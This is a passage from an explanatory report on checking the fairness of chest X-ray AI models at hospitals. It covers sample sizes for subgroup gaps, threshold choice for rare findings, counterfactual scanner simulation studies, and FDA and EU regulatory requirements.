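| ±5 points | 650 | 3,200 | 19,000 |
| ±3 points | 1,800 | 9,000 | 53,000 |

These are numbers of patients, not films, since repeat films of one patient add little information.

Checking accuracy takes far less data than checking fairness, which carries over to new hospitals less reliably. According to Sanayei and colleagues' sample-size table, 68 abnormal films are usually enough to confirm that a model with a claimed sensitivity of 95% does not fall below 85%.

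Even 650 ill patients per group may be too few. If the true gap is 5 points, an interval of plus or minus 5 points will include zero about half the time, and the hospital will miss the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital needs about 1,300 ill patients in each group.

A hospital needs even more films when its patient groups are unequal in size. The Boston test set has 53,576 films, of which roughly 150 show a Black patient with a pneumothorax and 1,310 show a White patient with one. With that mix, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 360 Black patients with a pneumothorax, and so about 129,000 films, even if every film shows a different person.

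These numbers also limit monitoring. A hospital with 40,000 patients a year, half of them women, would see about 680 women and 680 men with a pneumothorax if the Boston rate applied. It could measure the gap between the sexes to within 5 points once a year. It could measure the change from one year to the next only to within about 7 points, so the gap could worsen considerably before the hospital noticed. A new X-ray machine or a new version of the model is a good reason to test again before the year ends.

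### Options for a hospital with too few patients

Enriched sampling saves the most work. Since the FNR depends only on ill patients, the hospital can search its old reports for pneumothorax and ask a radiologist to confirm about 1,300 cases, instead of labelling 38,000 films. For the FPR, it can draw a random sample of healthy patients. At an FPR of 10%, about 280 healthy patients per group give an interval of plus or minus 5 points.

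This reduces the reading, but the archive still has to contain 1,300 cases. A report search also finds only the cases that the original radiologist noticed. If radiologists missed more disease in one group, the search will leave out those missed cases, and the test may miss the gap it was meant to find.

The hospital should also sample ill patients at random within each group. Sanayei and colleagues instead added 160 selected films, most of them chosen to expose failures. The model caught only 50% to 52.5% of the films with critical, unusual or solitary findings. Such films help find dangerous errors, but a gap between groups measured on them would depend on which difficult cases the researchers chose for each group. The researchers estimate that Trillium could collect over 80% of the full set of 410 films in six months of routine work, though the rarest cases would take up to three years.

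Several hospitals can also pool their results by calculating the gap within each hospital and then averaging the gaps. Merging the films first can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between groups. With 220 ill patients per group at each of three hospitals, the interval would be about plus or minus 9 points for each hospital and about plus or minus 5 for their average. But if the true gaps are 0, 4 and 8 points, the average of 4 is wrong for two of the three hospitals. Pooling makes most sense for hospitals with similar machines, patients and labelling.

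A hospital that accepts an interval of plus or minus 10 points around the measured gap needs only about 160 ill patients per group. That is enough to reveal gaps like the 30-point age gaps in Boston, but not to show that a model is fair, because a measured gap of zero would still be compatible with a true gap of nearly 10 points.

Finally, the hospital can test fewer groups. Four findings and four patient characteristics make 16 gaps to test. If all the true gaps were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. Choosing one or two important comparisons in advance reduces these false alarms, but the hospital then learns nothing about the other groups.

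### Rare findings and the threshold

The threshold matters most for rare findings, because a model can rank patients reasonably well and still give most of the ill ones scores below the threshold. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined both the ranking and the final decisions for rare findings in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* They trained networks separately on VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR, and tested each network on held-out films from the same collection.

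On the Vietnamese films, a GroupDRO model had the best ranking score and missed 54% of rare findings on average. Another network, trained with extra weight on rare findings in groups with few cases, had a slightly lower ranking score but missed 47%.

The researchers then kept this second network's scores and changed only its thresholds for rare findings. The original thresholds maximised F1. The new ones caught as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of the flagged films had the finding. Every row of the table below except the last gives the percentage of cases missed.

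| | Vietnam, F1 threshold | Vietnam, new threshold | Boston, F1 threshold | Boston, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare findings, all patients | 47.1 | 26.9 | 86.6 | 74.1 |
| Worst-served sex | 50.7 | 15.7 | 91.2 | 79.5 |
| Worst-served age group | 63.3 | 13.3 | 98.3 | 87.3 |
| Worst-served racial group | – | – | 94.5 | 88.0 |
| Worst-served insurance group | – | – | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| Rare findings flagged per 100 studies | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

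The new thresholds reduced missed cases in every row, but they widened the Boston model's racial gap. The worst-served racial group's miss rate was 8 points above the overall rate before the change and 14 points above it afterwards, because that group's miss rate fell by less than the overall rate did.

The Vietnamese results come from only 56 cases across five findings, and the overall miss rate of 26.9% is an average that gives each finding equal weight. The published rates for individual findings imply that the new thresholds missed 9 of the 56 cases, or 16%. About half of the 26.9% comes from atelectasis, where the model missed two of three cases. The equal weighting and the lack of a usable record of sex for half of the test films help explain how even the sex with the higher miss rate can have a lower rate than patients overall.

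The extra detections also required a lot of reading. On the 1,500 Vietnamese films, the new thresholds produced about 580 flags for rare findings, of which about 47 were correct. When the researchers required 10% of flags to be correct instead of 5%, the model raised fewer than half as many flags and had a miss rate of 31.3%. In Boston, the stricter rule lowered the miss rate from 86.6% to 81.1% and raised the number of flags only from 6.4 to 7.1 per 100 studies. Pham and colleagues treat the choice as clinical policy, which each hospital should settle with the people who will read the flagged films.

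### Simulating another scanner

A hospital with many films but few labels might try to predict how a model's performance will change. The usual way is to alter the brightness, contrast or sharpness of the developer's test films and measure how much worse the model does. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generative model to make more realistic changes.

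1. They train the generative model on films from both scanners. It learns from the images and from records of scanner and sex, but it does not need diagnoses.
2. For each film from the first scanner, the model works out a code for the features that scanner and sex don't explain, such as the patient's anatomy.
3. They change the recorded scanner and rebuild the film from the same code. The result should look like the same patient on the second scanner.
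4. They run the classifier on the rebuilt films. The patient's diagnosis is already known, so they can measure how much performance changes.

The researchers compared these predictions with real changes. In PadChest, they trained pneumonia classifiers on films from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on real films from another manufacturer's, matched for age and pneumonia rate. They repeated the experiment with men and women, training on one sex and testing on the other, and then changed scanner and sex together. A fourth experiment used mammograms from different scanners.

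| What changed | Results compared | Correlation with the real change | Kendall's τ | τ from ordering the settings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Sex | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The correlations are far higher than those for simple edits to the films, which were at most about 0.47 in the three chest experiments. But the higher correlations pool different settings, such as moving from Philips to IDC scanners and the reverse. Performance fell in one case and rose in the other, so a method that predicts only whether performance will rise or fall can achieve a high correlation.

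Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. In the scanner experiment, 81 of the 153 pairs compare classifiers from different settings. A method that ordered all of these correctly and guessed the rest would have an average τ of 81/153, or 0.53. The last column gives this value for each experiment.

For scanner changes, the actual τ is no better than the benchmark. The method correctly predicted that one scanner change would hurt performance and the other would help, but there is little evidence that it could predict which classifier would handle the change best. In the combined experiment, τ was slightly better than the benchmark. The correlation of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that a hospital can use the method to anticipate a change in performance, but much weaker evidence that the method can help it choose between products.

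Sex was harder to simulate than scanners by most measures. The method predicted the direction of the change in performance in 83% of cases, compared with 100% for scanners, and its results were inconsistent when the real test patients were women. Real performance also changed less between the sexes, so there was less change to predict.

Stammel and colleagues measured changes in average precision for the chest films and in AUROC for the mammograms, but they did not test the method on fairness gaps. Training on one sex and testing on the other does not show how a gap between men and women changes at a new hospital. In principle, a developer could simulate the new scanner for every test patient and compare FNRs by group. But the predicted gap would be the difference between two uncertain estimates, whose errors would cancel only if they were similar in both groups.

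The chest films also all came from one Spanish collection, so the tests did not cover differences in labelling between hospitals. Because the generative model was trained on films from both scanners, a hospital would have to contribute its own images, though not labels for them. The method could help a hospital decide what to test first, but it can't yet replace a local test of fairness.

### What US and EU regulators require

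Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. But in draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA said that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggested that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

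The draft also recommends reporting performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, though it sets no maximum fairness gap. Developers should give these results for each operating threshold where relevant, with confidence intervals for all estimates. A summary on Mondaq adds that developers should specify their statistical analysis, including the subgroups, in advance. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's recommendations also cover monitoring after a product goes on sale.

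None of this is binding, and even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal requirements. The FDA placed the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. The 2024 description of what the FDA's general guidance requires is therefore still accurate, but the agency now states clearly that it wants to see results from outside sites and for subgroups. A hospital can ask a developer for the same results.

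The European Union regulates medical AI under its medical device law and its AI Act, which classes such products as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the high-risk duties for medical devices will now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

From then on, the AI Act will require developers to use test data that represent the intended patients and take account of where the product will be used. Developers will also have to report performance for specific groups in the instructions for use, where appropriate, and hospitals will have to monitor the product in operation. The Act does not explicitly require testing at hospitals that did not supply training data, and it sets no maximum fairness gap. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor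 their products after sale.

Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), says that a developer that lawfully sold a model before the new duties' start date can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amended law also lets the European Commission limit duties that overlap with equally protective device rules. Before the amendments were adopted, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* described a separate proposal, then under negotiation, to take medical AI out of the high-risk category.

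The European Union now allows hospitals that use high-risk AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. This could make local fairness tests easier, but Cuatrecasas notes that the law does not require anyone to check for bias.
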